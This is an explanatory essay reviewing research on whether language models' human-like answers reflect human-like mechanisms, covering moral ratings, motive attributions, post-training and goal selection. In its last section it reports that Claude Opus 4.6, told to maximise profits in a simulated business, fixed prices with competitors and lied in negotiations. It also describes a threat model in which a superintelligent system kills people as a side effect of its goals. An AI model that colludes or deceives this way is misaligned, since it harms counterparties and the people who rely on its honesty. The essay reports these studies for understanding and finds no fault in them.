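Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice shows that human-looking behaviour can come from a very different process. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, discuss the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. The mechanism matters even to someone who only wants to predict a machine's behaviour, because two processes that produce the same behaviour in familiar situations can produce different behaviour in new ones.

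Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. Americans and four language models rated each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings of the original descriptions correlated almost perfectly with the human ratings (0.97 to 0.99). The researchers then changed a few words in each description, or sometimes only one letter, to give it a quite different meaning.

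| Description | Human average | GPT-4o-mini average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

On average, the changes moved human ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The instructions said that odd wording was not an error, so the model had no good reason to treat "shave" as a misprint. It seems to have responded more to the familiar sentence than to its new meaning. All four models are now old, and GPT-4o-mini was small, so current models may do much better. But the first set of ratings alone would have suggested that the models judged these acts as people do.

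*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on motives, which compared five models with people who had judged a doctor's response to fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept quiet or reported the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across these four cases, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character closely followed those of one sample of 125 people (correlations of 0.90 to 0.95).

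The models differed from people in how they rated the doctor's motives for speaking up. On a six-point scale, people rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet (a change of −0.01). All five models rated the doctor who reported it as more eager to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated that doctor as more hostile, by 0.66 points, while the models showed small or inconsistent changes. Wu and Dreher caution that they compared patterns of answers, not the mechanisms behind them. Even so, a user who finds that a chatbot's assessment of a colleague matches her own shouldn't assume that its assessment of the colleague's motives will match too.

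### Does more training make models less human?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predict what individual people do in psychology experiments, using data from 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, models that had only been pre-trained predicted people better than their post-trained versions did. Among Qwen models, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in a recent one.

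These gaps are small and don't contradict the persona theory. Developers train assistants to give correct answers, while participants in experiments often make mistakes. A model that plays a careful expert should therefore be worse at predicting those mistakes.

A model can also become less human-like by getting better at something humans do. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as models became better at predicting the next word, they became worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen argue that the models now predict words much better than human readers can.

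### From a chatbot's replies to a system's goals

Predicting a chatbot's next reply is much easier than predicting what a far more capable system will try to achieve. Users can check their guesses about replies every day, mostly in conversations like those the model was trained on, but nobody can yet check a guess about a superintelligent machine's goals. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots should not give people hope, he answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people who have contraception often use it to avoid having any. A system that behaves well under one set of conditions may likewise stop doing so once it has new options.

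A small experiment suggests that a model can talk like a person without choosing goals as people do, so fluent conversation is weak evidence of human-like choices elsewhere. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game in which players choose which of six potions to make and work out the recipe by trial and error. The 175 human players explored gradually, each in their own way. Most of the five models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly. Telling two of the models to answer as the student participants made them only slightly more human-like. Choosing a potion is very different from wanting power, so we can learn little about dangerous goals from this result.

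Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant character is the only source of goals in these systems. On one view, the underlying model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the model is an alien that wears the character as a mask and could take it off. They point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters.

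Much more post-training could therefore make the character a worse guide. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not find their theory less useful that year, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

Even a system that stayed human-like might not be safe. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as some human managers would. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which researchers could look for inside a model. That search could miss the danger Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which is a new kind of entity that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.
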